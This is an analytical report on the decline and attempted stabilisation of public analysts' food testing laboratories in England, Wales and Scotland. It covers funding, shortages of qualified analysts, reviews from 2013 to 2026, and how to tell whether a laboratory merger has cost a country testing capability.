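No central body funded or co-ordinated the public analysts' laboratories, and the National Audit Office identified this as a weakness in 2013. Central government therefore found it hard to monitor whether the laboratories could handle more demand or replace staff who left. Officials answered that the network had coped with the tests needed after that year's horsemeat fraud, with help from laboratories elsewhere in Europe. The auditors warned that if laboratories kept closing at the same rate, the network might not cope with a future incident.

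Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety at Queen's University Belfast, wrote *Elliott review into the integrity and assurance of food supply networks* (2014), the final report of the review that followed the fraud. He argued that those who inspect food and enforce the law must have access to "resilient, sustainable laboratory services", as quoted by Moran. He also recommended common standards for authenticity tests and a network of "Centres of Excellence". A parliamentary committee had raised similar concerns. Its chair, Anne McIntosh, said that both the committee and Elliott wanted more public analysts, and asked the government how it would provide them, according to UK Parliament's *Elliott Review into integrity and safety of meat products published* (2014).

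In its *Government response to the Elliott review* (2014), Defra, the department responsible for food and farming, agreed that the laboratories needed a long-term strategy but denied that there was a short-term problem, again because they had coped with the horsemeat tests in 2013. It promised to look for ways to standardise test methods, to help set up a virtual network of centres of excellence, and to encourage laboratories to share knowledge and capacity. It offered no money for council samples and set no target for the number of analysts. The Analytical Methods Working Group (AMWG), which advises the government on testing, also cited the horsemeat tests when it judged the existing framework for authenticity testing to be robust.

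The horsemeat tests were weaker evidence than these replies suggested. They showed that laboratories could carry out a few specific tests in large numbers with foreign help. According to ARC2020, much of the DNA testing for the British authorities took place in Berlin, under the supervision of a private UK company. Such an arrangement can work well in an emergency, but it is little evidence of what British laboratories could have done alone.

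The FSA did act on Elliott's proposal for a food crime unit, setting one up in 2014 to gather intelligence on food fraud. By 2019-20 the unit's yearly budget was £5.3 million, more than twice what the sampling programme had cost at its peak. Campbell complained that the agency had asked the Treasury for more money for the unit but not for public analysts. He suggested the money could have gone to trading standards teams, which would then have sent more samples to the laboratories.

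Moran had expected that, if the government did nothing, council laboratories would close within three to five years and leave the work to private companies. She worked for the largest of these companies, but she listed the risk of market failure among the disadvantages of this outcome. She wanted the council laboratories to form a shared service instead and work alongside the companies, but this did not happen. Three of the six English council laboratories had closed by 2019, and the other three were still open in 2022.

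### Was there enough capacity?

The prospect of leaving the European Union prompted a more detailed review, because British laboratories relied on European ones for some tests. The FSA commissioned it in two phases. MacDonald and Bradley carried out the first phase for Fera Science, a company that the government partly owned, and reported it in *Review of Official Laboratories in Feed and Food Enforcement* (2019). They sent a questionnaire to every laboratory designated for official testing of food or animal feed, and all of them replied.

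MacDonald and Bradley concluded that the UK as a whole had enough testing capability and capacity to meet the legal requirements on the first day after leaving the EU, but that the official laboratories alone did not. These laboratories had little or no ability to do some authenticity tests, to detect genetically modified ingredients or to measure all the regulated plant toxins. They also had gaps in testing for certain long-lasting pollutants and for packaging and other materials that touch food. They could pass this work to national reference laboratories, other British laboratories or partners overseas, and with these included, every test the review covered was available.

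The conclusion that Britain had enough laboratories applied only to normal enforcement and depended on continued access to laboratories abroad. It did not establish that the system could handle a major incident. In the second phase of the review, EY's *Review of the UK's official food and feed laboratories* (2019) repeated the finding, although there was no agreed way to measure capacity. Laboratories could also meet demand more easily because councils were sending fewer samples than before.

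MacDonald and Bradley found that all the laboratories had the instruments and skilled staff to introduce new methods if somebody paid for them. But setting up a missing test was too expensive unless a laboratory could count on a large number of samples. They recommended central planning and funding, long-term contracts that guaranteed enough work, and a small group of laboratories for each specialist test, so that two or three could share all the country's samples. The national reference laboratories would train them, and Fera Science, which held several of those designations, stood to gain some of that work. The argument is still sound, because concentrating rare tests in a few laboratories reduces the cost of each one.

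EY proposed a larger reform in which one central body would decide what to sample across the UK. A second would direct samples to particular laboratories and make sure that at least two suppliers could perform every official test. These bodies, rather than councils, would also appoint the public analysts. To help pay for testing, EY suggested a levy on food businesses. It estimated that charging 0.01 per cent of revenue, with the first £100,000 exempt, would raise about £9.3 million, roughly four times the peak cost of the cancelled sampling programme. The levy would have made laboratories less dependent on council budgets.

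The National Audit Office examined the subject again in June 2019, three months after EY reported, and found that the government had no coherent view of what a financially sustainable food regulation system would look like. It also found that work on leaving the EU had slowed some of the FSA's reforms. It recommended that the FSA work out how much sampling it needed to be confident that businesses were managing risks, including fraud. In a statement published by the University of Reading, the FSA accepted that its sampling strategy should include such an assessment. In 2022, however, the agency told its board that there was no accurate way to determine an ideal number of samples.

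## Attempts to stabilise the laboratories in England and Wales, 2019 to 2026

Only five public analysts' laboratories remained in England and Wales in 2022. In September of that year, the Food Standards Agency (FSA) presented its board with a three-phase plan to stabilise them. Phase One had begun in 2020, when the agency started buying food from shops each year and paying the laboratories to test it. Phase Two would add new money from 2022 to 2025. Phase Three would then secure the laboratories' long-term future under an arrangement the agency had yet to choose.

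### What the agency thought had gone wrong

The laboratories could still meet existing demand for most kinds of test. The agency expected this to change, because the laboratories' income depended on council samples and councils had told it not to expect many more. Its survey of councils in February 2022 drew 36 responses, some on behalf of several councils. Most of the samples these councils took were for allergen tests or meat and fish species tests, which were among the cheapest. The councils wanted to do more DNA testing, particularly of novel foods and meats, and to check more cereals, herbs and spices for mould toxins. More than 80 per cent reported delays to their results, usually because the pandemic had disrupted couriers or because samples had to go abroad.

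Foreign laboratories had also become a less reliable fallback. When MacDonald and Bradley judged in 2019 that the UK had enough testing, they included overseas partners. By 2022 EU ports were detaining some British samples and councils were waiting longer for results, so gaps in domestic testing mattered more than in 2019.

The agency decided against relying on the simplest remedy, which was to pay councils to take more samples, as the national programme had done until 2016-17. It knew of no sound way to set a target number, and thought fewer, better-chosen samples could find more problems. It also pointed out that extra samples in areas councils already tested would not bring back specialist tests.

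The point about specialist tests is sound. Analysing a few hundred more allergen samples won't equip a laboratory to test for chemicals that leach from packaging, which it may need to do only once in several years, during an emergency. But laboratories had closed because they earned too little from routine samples, and the plan preserved some of that income by continuing the shop surveys.

### Four options

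The agency compared four options. It ruled out doing nothing because earlier reviews had urged it to act and it feared that some tests would be unavailable.

The second option was a central laboratory service, which the FSA would own and fund, like the one that tests food for bacteria in England. The agency accepted that such a service could fill every gap, give councils good value and be resilient in the long run, but objected to the cost and delay. The paper described the costs as "exceedingly high" but gave no estimate. The agency had no laboratory to build on, councils had contracts with the current laboratories, and the Netherlands had taken 14 years to centralise. More of the five laboratories might also have closed before a central one opened.

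The third option was to relax the requirements for official laboratories so that more private ones could do the work. The agency expected companies to offer the profitable tests and drop the rest, which it believed had happened in forensic science after the government closed the Forensic Science Service. Private laboratories were already testing most official food samples, and the agency saw the same gaps beginning to appear.

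Under the fourth option, targeted support, the agency would identify missing tests, rank them by risk and pay existing laboratories to fill the gaps. It had funded and directed the national reference laboratories for decades without owning them, and it proposed a similar arrangement for the public analysts' laboratories. The support could start quickly and go to both council and company laboratories. If a laboratory closed or lost its accreditation, the agency could move the money to another.

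The board approved this option. It was a reasonable choice, since only five laboratories were left and no other scheme could start within a year or two. But the agency acknowledged that it would support laboratories it didn't control, with no guarantee that any would stay open. Councils would still decide how many samples to send, and each owner could still close its laboratory for local reasons.

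### What £2.1 million a year could buy

The FSA had secured £2.1 million a year for 2022-25 in the government's 2021 spending review, roughly doubling its budget for this area. In cash terms, this was more than the cancelled sampling programme had cost in an average year and almost as much as the £2.2 million it had cost in its most expensive year, 2013-14, but prices had risen since then.

The two sums also paid for different things. Councils had bid for the old money to have samples tested, so much of it would have reached laboratories as payment for work, whereas the new money also had to cover reference laboratories, research, training and the planning of Phase Three. In 2023 the Food Standards Agency reported about £600,000 in grants to public analysts' laboratories, and average spending of £558,000 a year on the shop surveys since 2020. Even if all the grant money arrived in one year,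 grants and surveys together would come to about £1.2 million, a little over half the old programme's peak. Actual spending was somewhat higher, because the agency was also paying for some council sampling of imported food and, from 2022-23, of products it suspected of breaking food standards.

Under the Food Standards Agency's terms, a laboratory would receive the new money for a stated purpose, with performance targets and no long-term commitment from the agency. The agency told its board that this was "not core funding", which would have helped to pay a laboratory's standing costs every year. The terms protected public money if a laboratory closed and left the agency free to choose another model later. They were less helpful to a manager deciding whether to replace a retiring scientist, because the new salary would continue after the grant ended.

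### Missing tests and the grants

To decide where to spend the money, the agency had asked the Government Chemist to survey the five laboratories. They reported ten areas in which British official laboratories had little or no capability. The clearest case was the complete lack of testing for genetically modified organisms (GMOs), a weakness MacDonald and Bradley had noted in 2019. The laboratories also tended to test for particular substances and made little use of general screening, so they could miss an unexpected contaminant. For allergens they relied on ELISA, an antibody test, and lacked a second technique, such as DNA analysis, to confirm the result.

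*Annual science update to the FSA Board* (Pierce, 2026) describes some of the work that followed. The table lists the 2022 gaps alongside the relevant grants and research from that update and the agency's 2023 paper.

| Gap reported in 2022 | Later grants or research |
|---|---|
| GMOs | Grant for DNA testing, 2023 |
| Second method for allergens | Grant for allergen testing, 2023 |
| Pesticides and veterinary medicine residues | Targeted grants, 2023 |
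| Isotope tests for meat authenticity; geographical origin | Targeted grants for authenticity testing, 2023; review of methods for country of origin |
| Rapid screening of herbs and spices | Research on methods |
| General screening for unknown substances | Pilot study on how to accredit such methods, 2025/26 |
| Food supplements | None named |
| Materials that touch food | Planned study of PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals, in packaging |

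After receiving a grant for a new test, a laboratory still has to buy or adapt an instrument, show that the method works and obtain accreditation for it. Pierce reports that grants have established digital PCR, a technique for measuring DNA, as a new official method. Her summary of the grants does not mention GMOs, so it is uncertain whether an official laboratory in Great Britain can now test for GMOs. Food supplements and packaging look like the weakest areas, because neither appears among the grants the agency described.

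The laboratories and the agency give different figures for the funding. In *Positive outcomes from government funding in infrastructure support*, a talk for the Association of Public Analysts, Jane White and Jon Griffin said that all five laboratories received grants of up to £160,000 in 2023 and shared another £300,000 for work on pesticides, veterinary residues and authenticity. In its September 2023 paper, the agency reported about £500,000 for four laboratories and another £100,000 for those three areas. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same scheme, since the agency was still making the payments when its paper appeared.

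White and Griffin also gave an example of how modest support could help. The agency helped to pay for laboratories to join a trial of methods for measuring cannabidiol, a cannabis compound sold in oils and foods, along with related controlled substances. Participating laboratories could validate their own methods and then use them on official samples. In a second trial, on arsenic, laboratories compared their results with those from more modern techniques.

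Reference laboratories received money too. By September 2023 the Food Standards Agency had developed 13 new methods and planned six more that year, partly because Britain had lost access to the EU laboratories that used to develop them. It also wanted the reference laboratories to offer an affordable range of complex tests, and by 2026, according to Pierce, official laboratories had subsidised access to them. This subsidy is probably the most useful change in the programme, because price had previously kept most council samples out of the reference laboratories.

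The agency set performance targets for March 2025. Laboratories with grants had to gain or keep accreditation in at least two priority areas. Reference laboratories had to develop at least six methods, pass at least four on to official laboratories, and have contracts to carry out tests during major incidents. These targets measured capability but did little to measure capacity, since none set a minimum number of analysts or a number of samples that the system should be able to test in a bad week.

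### Whether the support stopped the closures

The Food Standards Agency claimed in its 2023 paper that its support had "stopped further lab closures". It reported that no public analysts' laboratory had closed since 2019 and that the number of chemical, compositional and authenticity samples had stopped falling, apart from a dip in 2020/21 during the pandemic.

The first part still appears to be true. The main text of a later Food Standards Agency review states that three laboratories closed between June 2018 and June 2023, but the agency's replies to respondents in the same document correct this. Only Worcestershire closed in that period, at the end of 2018. Staffordshire and West Yorkshire had ended their public analyst work in early 2018.

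The same five laboratories are on the Food Standards Agency's list of designated sites, which the agency last updated on 30 June 2026, when it removed a meat company's site for *Trichinella* testing. Food Standards Scotland's *Official feed and food laboratories* also names laboratories in England and Wales that the two agencies designate jointly. UKAS, the national accreditation body, reissued its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for Lancashire's laboratory in February. Designation and accreditation are good evidence that a laboratory is still open, though they don't show how busy it is.

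This is a break from the previous decade, when the number of laboratories in England and Wales fell from nine in 2013 to five at the end of 2018. At that rate, all five would have closed by about mid-2026.

It is harder to establish that the agency's money prevented further closures. The closures stopped at the end of 2018, more than a year before the first shop survey and about four years before the grants. The remaining laboratories could also earn more by taking on customers from those that had closed, and two of the five belong to companies with other business. Scotland's four council laboratories, which are outside the FSA's programme, have also stayed open, though they had survived the 2010s too.

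The shop surveys probably helped. White and Griffin reported that the laboratories took and tested more than 1,000 samples for the survey in 2020 and again in 2021/22, about a tenth of the number of non-microbiological samples that councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland took in 2019. If the five laboratories had shared the yearly £558,000 equally, each would have received about £112,000 a year. The West Yorkshire laboratory closed when its owners expected it to lose a little over £100,000 a year. Survey income is not all profit, since the laboratory has to buy and test the food, but work on this scale could plausibly affect an owner's decision about whether to close. The evidence supports the claim that the agency's spending made closures less likely, but not the stronger claim that it stopped them.

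The claim that sampling has stabilised is less certain. It had settled at about 10,400 samples a year, little more than a third of the 2013/14 figure. The FSA paid for some of the samples councils took from 2022-23, so the number councils funded themselves could have fallen further even if the total held steady. Pierce's account of the laboratories in 2025/26 includes no figure for council sampling, so it is unclear whether the total has held since 2023.

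### The shortage of public analysts

While the number of laboratories held steady, the number of people who could sign their certificates continued to fall. White counted 23 analysts in 2021. Her later talk with Griffin also gave a total of 23, but its figures for England, Wales and Scotland add up to 22. Those figures included people who held the qualification without a council appointment. In 2023, Kent's laboratory gave the Food Standards Agency a figure of 22 for Great Britain. By September 2026, according to Pierce, the UK had fewer than 20 qualified analysts. The counts may use slightly different definitions, but together they suggest a small and shrinking group.

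Nine laboratories now share those analysts, an average of about two each. In 2023 one laboratory had only one. If a sole analyst falls ill, the instruments can keep running, but nobody on the staff can sign a certificate for court, and the council would have to appoint an analyst from elsewhere.

The Food Standards Agency put the average number of newly qualified analysts and food examiners appointed in England each year between June 2018 and June 2023 at zero. One possible reason is the difficulty of the MChemA qualification. Part B had a pass rate of only 20 per cent until the examiners made it an open-book exam. When Kent's laboratory described the change to the agency in 2023, the new format had been in use for only two years, which was too short a time to judge its effect.

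Minton, Treharne & Davies, which runs the Cardiff laboratory, by contrast told the agency that its potential candidates were willing to study but saw few posts to move into, a service in long decline and a heavy workload for those who qualified. It said that thirty years earlier a laboratory might have had five or more people who were qualified or close to it, and vacancies came up every few months. Now a laboratory had one or two such people, and there was perhaps one vacancy a year in the whole country. On this view, the supply of analysts had shrunk to match demand, and an easier examination would only produce qualified people who could not find posts.

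Both explanations fit the lack of new appointments. The Cardiff company has an interest in defending a qualification its own analysts hold, but its argument about jobs is persuasive because posts had declined along with laboratories and samples. It also conceded that the remaining staff would struggle in an emergency. A service with enough analysts for an ordinary week can still be left badly short-staffed by an incident or by the retirement of two analysts.

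One respondent suggested letting scientists qualify separately for parts of the job, such as chemical analysis or labelling. The agency decided against this because an analyst may have to answer several kinds of question about one sample. Instead, it proposed recognising equivalent qualifications from countries that have free trade agreements with the UK. But neither the agency nor those it consulted knew of any such qualification, so the change is unlikely to bring in many analysts soon.

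The agency also spent £72,000 on training in 2025/26. Eight students sat MChemA examinations in 2025, and Pierce expects this to increase the number of analysts significantly. If all eight qualified, the profession would grow by at least 40 per cent, but the MChemA has three parts, and a student who sits one paper may still be years from finishing. At the old pass rate for Part B, only one or two out of eight would pass. Those who qualify will need a laboratory that can afford to employ them, because training grants do not pay for permanent posts.

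### Food examiners and microbiology

Laboratories that test food for bacteria have been more stable, as the UK Health Security Agency's *Audit of official laboratories capabilities and accreditation status in the UK* (2025) shows. The audit covers the position in 2023, and all 14 official microbiology laboratories in the UK replied to it.

| Year | Food examiners | Laboratories | Examiners per laboratory |
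|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 55 | 17 | 3.2 |
| 2016 | 40 | 14 | 2.9 |
| 2019 | 45 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 2023 | 39 | 14 | 2.8 |

The number of examiners fell by 29 per cent in ten years. Nearly all of that fall came before 2016, when three laboratories also dropped out of the count. The number has since risen and fallen again, ending one below its 2016 level. The loss of six examiners between 2019 and 2023 could be the start of a new decline or an ordinary fluctuation in a small group. The UK Health Security Agency responded by recommending more resources for training and keeping examiners, but the audit records no action on this.

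The work is also unevenly spread. Thirteen laboratories reported how many official samples they receive in a typical year. One receives 6,400, about 40 per cent of the total, and four receive fewer than ten each. Those four may do plenty of other testing, but they get little practice with official samples.

Gaps in microbiological testing follow the same pattern as those in chemistry. No official laboratory could test cheese or milk powder for the toxins that *Staphylococcus* bacteria produce, and none could test food for viruses such as norovirus. Only one was accredited to test infant formula for *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can endanger newborn babies. Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to. For example, the UK has an agreement with an EU laboratory for the staphylococcal toxin test and last sent it an official sample in 2017.

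The audit also offers some evidence that targeted help can work. In 2013 only two or three laboratories (the audit gives both figures) were accredited to detect *E. coli* strains that make Shiga toxin, which can cause kidney failure. EU law set a limit for these strains in sprouted seeds that year, and the national reference laboratory ran practical workshops in 2013 and 2019. By 2023 six laboratories were accredited. After a workshop on testing how long food stays safe to eat, however, the number of laboratories offering that service stayed at seven. Training seems to help most when laboratories also have a reason to expect samples, so it would probably help less with the many chemical tests that councils rarely order.

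### From Phase Three to another review

The grants continued after Phase Two was due to end, but on a smaller scale. According to Pierce, the FSA's open grant scheme gave public analysts' laboratories £317,000 in 2025/26, about half the £600,000 that the agency had reported in 2023. The money paid for digital PCR, work on a test for the preservative EDTA, accreditation, and the maintenance of essential instruments such as mass spectrometers. Accreditation and maintenance are running costs that core funding would cover, but the grants did not commit the agency to paying for them again.

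A recent incident showed that part of the laboratory system could respond quickly. An oil used by several manufacturers of infant formula contained cereulide, a bacterial toxin, and the agency needed rapid tests of individual products and batches. Pierce credits the national reference laboratory for microbiology, which the UK Health Security Agency runs, with a central part in the response. The incident is little evidence that the public analysts' laboratories, where most of the decline had occurred, could handle a sudden rise in demand.

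Phase Three was supposed to settle how the country would maintain these laboratories in the long term. In 2022 the Food Standards Agency listed three options. It could direct the existing laboratories more closely, build a central laboratory for all food and animal feed, or centralise and fund only the specialist tests. A year later the agency was considering a "hub and spoke" arrangement, in which a centre of excellence would co-ordinate the existing laboratories. It planned to work out the details in 2023-24 and start the following year, if its board agreed and the money was available.

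In September 2026 the agency was instead planning another review. Pierce announced that in 2026/27 the review would examine whether the current laboratory model is sustainable and where it could grow. It will also consider how to add surge capacity and work more closely with other public bodies. Phase Three was meant to answer largely the same questions two years earlier. Pierce's plans for the laboratories do not include a chosen model or a budget for one.

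The review will have to allow for a planned agreement with the EU on food, animal and plant health rules. Under the agreement, Britain might rejoin some EU-wide surveys and need more monitoring where its rules have diverged. British reference laboratories might also reconnect with the EU network that used to supply them with methods. These changes could bring the laboratories more work, but whether that work reaches the public analysts will depend on which tests the surveys require and who pays for them.

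## Scotland's plan for a nationally funded laboratory service

Scotland has kept its four public analysts' laboratories while England and Wales have lost most of theirs. The city councils of Aberdeen, Dundee, Edinburgh and Glasgow own one each, and together they serve nearly all of Scotland's 32 councils. In 2022 Food Standards Scotland (FSS) decided to ask ministers for a plan to fund them nationally, because it no longer expected council budgets to sustain them. By mid-2026 the laboratories still had no national funding, but all four were open.

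Losing these laboratories could do more harm than similar losses elsewhere in the UK because they also test Scottish food for bacteria, according to Food Standards Scotland's *Official Food and Feed Laboratories* (2019), a paper for the agency's board. In 1996 and 2016, the laboratories helped investigate national outbreaks of *E. coli* O157, which can cause severe food poisoning.

### Why councils can leave the cost to others

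Each of the four owners pays its laboratory's core costs from its own budget. The other 28 councils have no duty to use the laboratories or to help maintain them. In Food Standards Scotland's *Official Food and Feed Laboratory Services in Scotland* (2022), officials told the board that many of these councils had withdrawn from earlier commitments to maintain and invest in the service.

This is a free-rider problem, because every council benefits from having the laboratories but can save money by leaving others to pay for them. If the four laboratories had standing costs of £3.2 million a year, shared equally among all 32 councils, each would pay £100,000. If one council stopped paying, it would save £100,000, while each of the other 31 would pay only about £3,200 more. The laboratories would stay open, so the council that left would lose very little. But every other council has the same incentive,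 and if all 28 that don't own a laboratory stopped paying, the four owners would have to pay £800,000 each.

A council that withdraws still pays for any tests it orders, but it benefits for free from the laboratories' readiness to respond in an emergency. Contaminated food crosses council boundaries, so a laboratory that traces an outbreak protects people whose councils contribute nothing to it.

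FSS and the Scottish Government also benefited from the laboratories, relying on them during major incidents without a formal agreement to commission work from the councils that owned them. In the seven years to 2022, FSS gave the laboratories £150,000 to £200,000 a year to test samples for its national programme, while the councils paid the standing costs.

Competition made it harder for the laboratories to co-operate. Some councils put their testing out to tender, so the four laboratories bid against each other and against private companies. In 2018 one council moved its food testing to a commercial laboratory. By 2022 Food Standards Scotland had found that the laboratories were duplicating some routine tests while other areas had gaps. Competition probably contributed to this, since councils most often pay for routine tests.

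### The shared service that councils did not adopt

In 2018 the Society of Local Authority Chief Executives, which represents senior council managers, proposed putting all four laboratories under single management, where they would become centres of excellence for testing food, water and the environment. It was the latest of several reviews over about 20 years. Food Standards Scotland reported that everybody involved agreed on the benefits of a shared service, but no majority supported going ahead with one, so no formal proposal reached the political leaders of CoSLA, the association of Scottish councils.

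The FSS papers do not explain why the councils held back, but the free-rider problem is a likely reason. A council could favour a shared service and still not want to replace occasional payments for tests with a fixed yearly contribution. A council without a laboratory would pay least if the others set up and funded the service. The four councils that owned laboratories also stood to lose some control over their staff and equipment.

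FSS supported the proposal but had no authority over the laboratories' management or money. It concluded in 2019 that reform would need the support of all 32 councils and the Scottish Government. The pandemic and the UK's departure from the EU then delayed further work.

### Fewer samples and fewer officers

Scottish councils took 35 per cent fewer samples in 2019 than in 2014, according to Food Safety News' *Food testing gets overhaul in Scotland; feeder mice issue revisited*. In 2020-21 they took 2,558, the lowest on record and 77 per cent below the 2015 figure. Even if all of these had gone to the four laboratories, each would have received an average of about 640, or 12 a week.

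The 77 per cent fall implies that councils took about 11,100 samples in 2015. If the 2014 total was similar, they took about 7,200 in 2019, so a little over half of the fall to 2020-21 came during the pandemic. Councils expected to take only 3,500 samples in 2021-22, about half the estimated 2019 figure, and sampling was still below its pre-pandemic level in spring 2026.

Food Standards Scotland attributed part of the earlier decline to better targeting, but also found that sampling had regularly faced budget cuts. Councils were also short of people to take samples. In December 2021 they had the equivalent of 202 full-time qualified food officers and estimated that they needed 380, according to Food Safety News' *Local authority resources and lab capability on Scotland’s food standards agenda*. Food Safety News' *UK food agencies voice concerns about status of inspection activities* (2025)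 reported that a fifth of Scottish food safety posts were vacant or their holders unavailable at the end of 2024. More money for laboratory tests would therefore have a limited effect unless councils could also find officers to collect the samples.

### What FSS proposed in 2022

The FSS board approved a new surveillance strategy in March 2022. FSS was then spending about £150,000 a year on sampling and estimated that the new programme could cost £600,000. Part of the money would pay for import checks and yearly tests of 40 to 60 samples of each food that FSS had reason to suspect. The rest would pay for a broad survey of everyday foods every five years and a large survey of a single food every two years.

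Council officers would collect the samples for the targeted tests and import checks, and the public analysts' laboratories would analyse them. Food Safety News reported that the two larger kinds of survey might need an outside specialist, so some of the £600,000 might not have gone to the four laboratories. In June FSS put the figure at £500,000 to £700,000 a year for food and animal feed together, and told the board that even this would not be enough to sustain the laboratories.

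FSS therefore asked the board that month to support national funding for the laboratories themselves. It offered two models. In the first, the councils would keep their laboratories but run them as one service under a formal agreement. The money would be ring-fenced, so councils could not spend it on anything else. Each laboratory could combine routine tests with its own specialism, as in Ireland. In the second, the four laboratories would become a single national service under the Scottish Government or FSS.

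Both models address the free-rider problem, because a laboratory's core funding would no longer depend on each council's decision to contribute. The shared service would cause less disruption but would still need the councils to co-operate. A national service would have clearer authority to merge work or share facilities with health and environmental laboratories. FSS recognised that a national service might neglect the laboratories' other work for councils, such as testing water and checking for *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. A national service might also reduce the laboratories' income from private contracts.

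Neither model would have made Scotland self-sufficient. FSS had concluded in 2019 that the Scottish laboratories could not feasibly or cost-effectively cover every specialism and would need to share some work across the UK.

FSS did not publish a cost for either model. It argued that replacing lost scientists and equipment later would be expensive, which is plausible, but ministers could not compare that expense with the cost of reform. According to the minutes (Food Standards Scotland, 2022), board members asked what the laboratories would cost the agency, and the head of science, Jacqui McElhiney, could not yet say definitively. The board strongly supported keeping the service in the public sector. It agreed that its chair, Heather Kelman, would ask ministers to commission a business case to cost the options and identify the best one.

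### What happened after the request to ministers

By the time of the request, the Scottish Government had turned down a separate FSS bid for more money and planned to hold the agency's budget at £22.7 million a year for four years from 2023-24. FSS had warned its board that ministers might commission a business case and still not fund the result.

Later reports from Food Standards Scotland (FSS) give no indication that ministers commissioned one. Its *Annual Science Update* (2025) describes a new attempt, which began when the chair wrote to the public health minister after the board discussed the laboratories again in December 2024. This resulted in a working group led by Public Health Scotland, with officials from FSS, CoSLA and the Scottish Government. The group began to design a "target operating model", a plan for how a more resilient service would work, and intended to consult interested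 organisations towards the end of the 2025/26 financial year.

In December 2025 the board was still waiting for a decision. The minutes, published the following March, record that the laboratories remained a concern and that the Scottish Government needed to make its direction clear over the next few months (Food Standards Scotland, 2026).

Food Standards Scotland's *Strategic Risk Register* of June 2026 gives no sign of such a decision. It lists a risk that FSS will fail to maintain effective food surveillance, partly because of low investment in the laboratories. FSS scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, and this one scored 75, the same as in each of the previous seven quarters, against a target of 25. FSS estimated the likelihood of surveillance failing at 26 to 50 per cent, but surveillance could fail without a laboratory closing.

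According to the same register, Scotland still had no central ring-fenced budget for food surveillance or for maintaining public testing. FSS still had no formal management role or financial authority over the laboratories. It had also been unable to implement the March 2022 surveillance strategy because of budget pressure and competing demands.

FSS has since linked the laboratories' future to SAFER, a programme to reform how Scotland enforces food law. SAFER could protect the existing council laboratories or create a new model, which is much the same choice that FSS presented in 2022. In June 2026 FSS rated the SAFER action on laboratories 10 per cent complete and had moved its completion date from 2025/26 to 2027/28. The programme had not yet defined a structure or budget that would fully solve the laboratories' problems.

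Food Standards Scotland's *Strategic Issue Register*, from the same month, rates the problems in council food enforcement as very severe, its highest category. Demand for qualified staff in environmental health and public analyst services far exceeded supply, as in the rest of the UK. The wider SAFER reforms were due to continue until 2028/29 and depended on further funding.

### What FSS later spent on surveillance

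Food Standards Scotland (FSS) spent £200,000 on targeted food sampling in 2023-24, according to its *Annual targeted food sampling programme 2023-24*. This was a third of the £600,000 estimate for the whole strategy. The money paid for the collection and analysis of 1,215 samples of 16 types of food, at an average cost of about £165 per sample. There were about 76 samples per type on average, more than the 40 to 60 in the plan. The targeted part of the strategy therefore went ahead at roughly the intended scale, and the shortfall was mainly in other parts.

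The broad survey of everyday foods should have started in 2023/24. In December 2025, FSS reported a pilot of 311 samples from six retailers. It had also arranged more than 900 targeted samples for 2025/26 and given the laboratories a £30,000 grant for equipment and accreditation. FSS described its support that year as additional funding, so total spending on food surveillance may have risen above £200,000, but the science update does not give the total. FSS also spent about £1.4 million on animal feed programmes over 2024/25 and 2025/26, which covered official controls in general, not only laboratory tests.

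Any increase may be short-lived. In a paper on its plans for 2026/27, Food Standards Scotland (2026) proposed cutting research and data spending by 44 per cent and expected this to limit surveillance. The same percentage cut to a £200,000 sampling programme would leave £112,000, or £28,000 for each laboratory. The agency may protect the targeted samples, since its risk register includes a plan to ring-fence money for them within the research budget.

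### Why all four laboratories are still open

All four laboratories remain on Food Standards Scotland's list of official laboratories, and the agency describes them in its science update as part of its current sampling programme. UKAS reissued the accreditation schedules for Edinburgh's laboratory in February 2025 and Dundee's in December 2025 (UKAS, 2025).

Council sampling does not explain why Scotland's laboratories survived, because it fell about as fast there as in England in the 2010s, although the two countries' figures may cover slightly different work. FSS's money is also unlikely to have been decisive. If the four laboratories had shared the £200,000 for 2023-24 equally, each would have received £50,000, less than half of what each English or Welsh laboratory would receive from the FSA's shop surveys if that money were also shared equally.

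The laboratories' other work is a more likely explanation. Microbiology, water tests and private contracts can help pay for the buildings and managers that food analysis also needs. A council that closed its whole laboratory would have to find new suppliers for all these services. But this protection is only partial, because an owner can close one part of a laboratory, as the West Yorkshire councils did.

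Ownership may also have helped. Each Scottish laboratory belongs to a single city council, which can choose to cover the laboratory's losses, whereas the West Yorkshire committee required its laboratory to break even. A large council may value a local laboratory enough to pay for it even when neighbouring councils do not contribute. However, the Staffordshire and Worcestershire laboratories also belonged to single councils, and both closed.

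The owners also saved money in ways that did not reduce the number of laboratories. By 2022 they lacked funds to upgrade equipment, introduce new techniques and train staff, and they had difficulty keeping skilled scientists. The survival of all four laboratories is therefore much better evidence of Scotland's continued capacity than of its continued capability.

FSS was making a case for money when it described an "imminent risk" in 2022, so it may have overstated the urgency. But four years without a closure do not show that the risk was small. If each of the four laboratories had an independent 5 per cent chance of closing in any year, the chance of all of them surviving four years would be about 44 per cent.

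## Mergers and closures of food laboratories in other countries

In 2019 the Netherlands merged two public food laboratories into one institute. Canada plans to close a food laboratory with 17 staff in 2028 and move its essential work elsewhere. Both governments wanted to save money, and neither expected food testing to suffer. It is therefore hard to tell from their announcements whether a country is reorganising its laboratories or losing them.

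### Telling a merger from a loss

To tell whether a laboratory closure has reduced a country's testing capability, evaluators need to measure four things before the change and again a few years later: the tests on offer, the specialist staff, the turnaround time and the surge capacity for emergencies. If all four hold up, the change is a merger that has preserved the country's capability, but if any of them worsens substantially and nothing makes up for it, the country has lost capability.

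After a merger or closure, the range of tests is the easiest thing to check. Each laboratory's accreditation schedule lists the methods it is accredited to use, so anyone can compare the schedules from before and after. A test that moves to another laboratory remains available only if that laboratory gains accreditation for it and inspectors can afford it.

Staffing is harder to compare, because total staff numbers may not show the loss of a specialist. An institute with 100 chemists may have only one who can interpret an unusual allergen result. The most useful figure is the number of people who can carry out each test and defend the result in court.

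Turnaround time is the number of days between a sample's arrival and the laboratory's report. An average can hide long waits for a few samples, so a laboratory should also publish how long the slowest tenth of samples take. Delays matter most for fresh food and for imports that cannot leave a port without a result.

Surge capacity can fall even if the other three measures stay the same. Suppose two laboratories each test 60 samples a week for allergens and could each test 100. In an emergency, they could take on 80 extra samples a week between them. If they merge into one laboratory that can test 140 samples a week, it could still handle the 120 routine samples, so the loss would go unnoticed in an ordinary week, but it could take on only 20 extra in an emergency.

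Merging laboratories also concentrates risk. In its 2022 paper, the Food Standards Agency wanted laboratories to avoid duplicating each other's work, but did not want the country to depend on only one laboratory for any test. Achieving both is difficult because a single national laboratory avoids duplication, but a fire or lost accreditation there could stop a test throughout the country.

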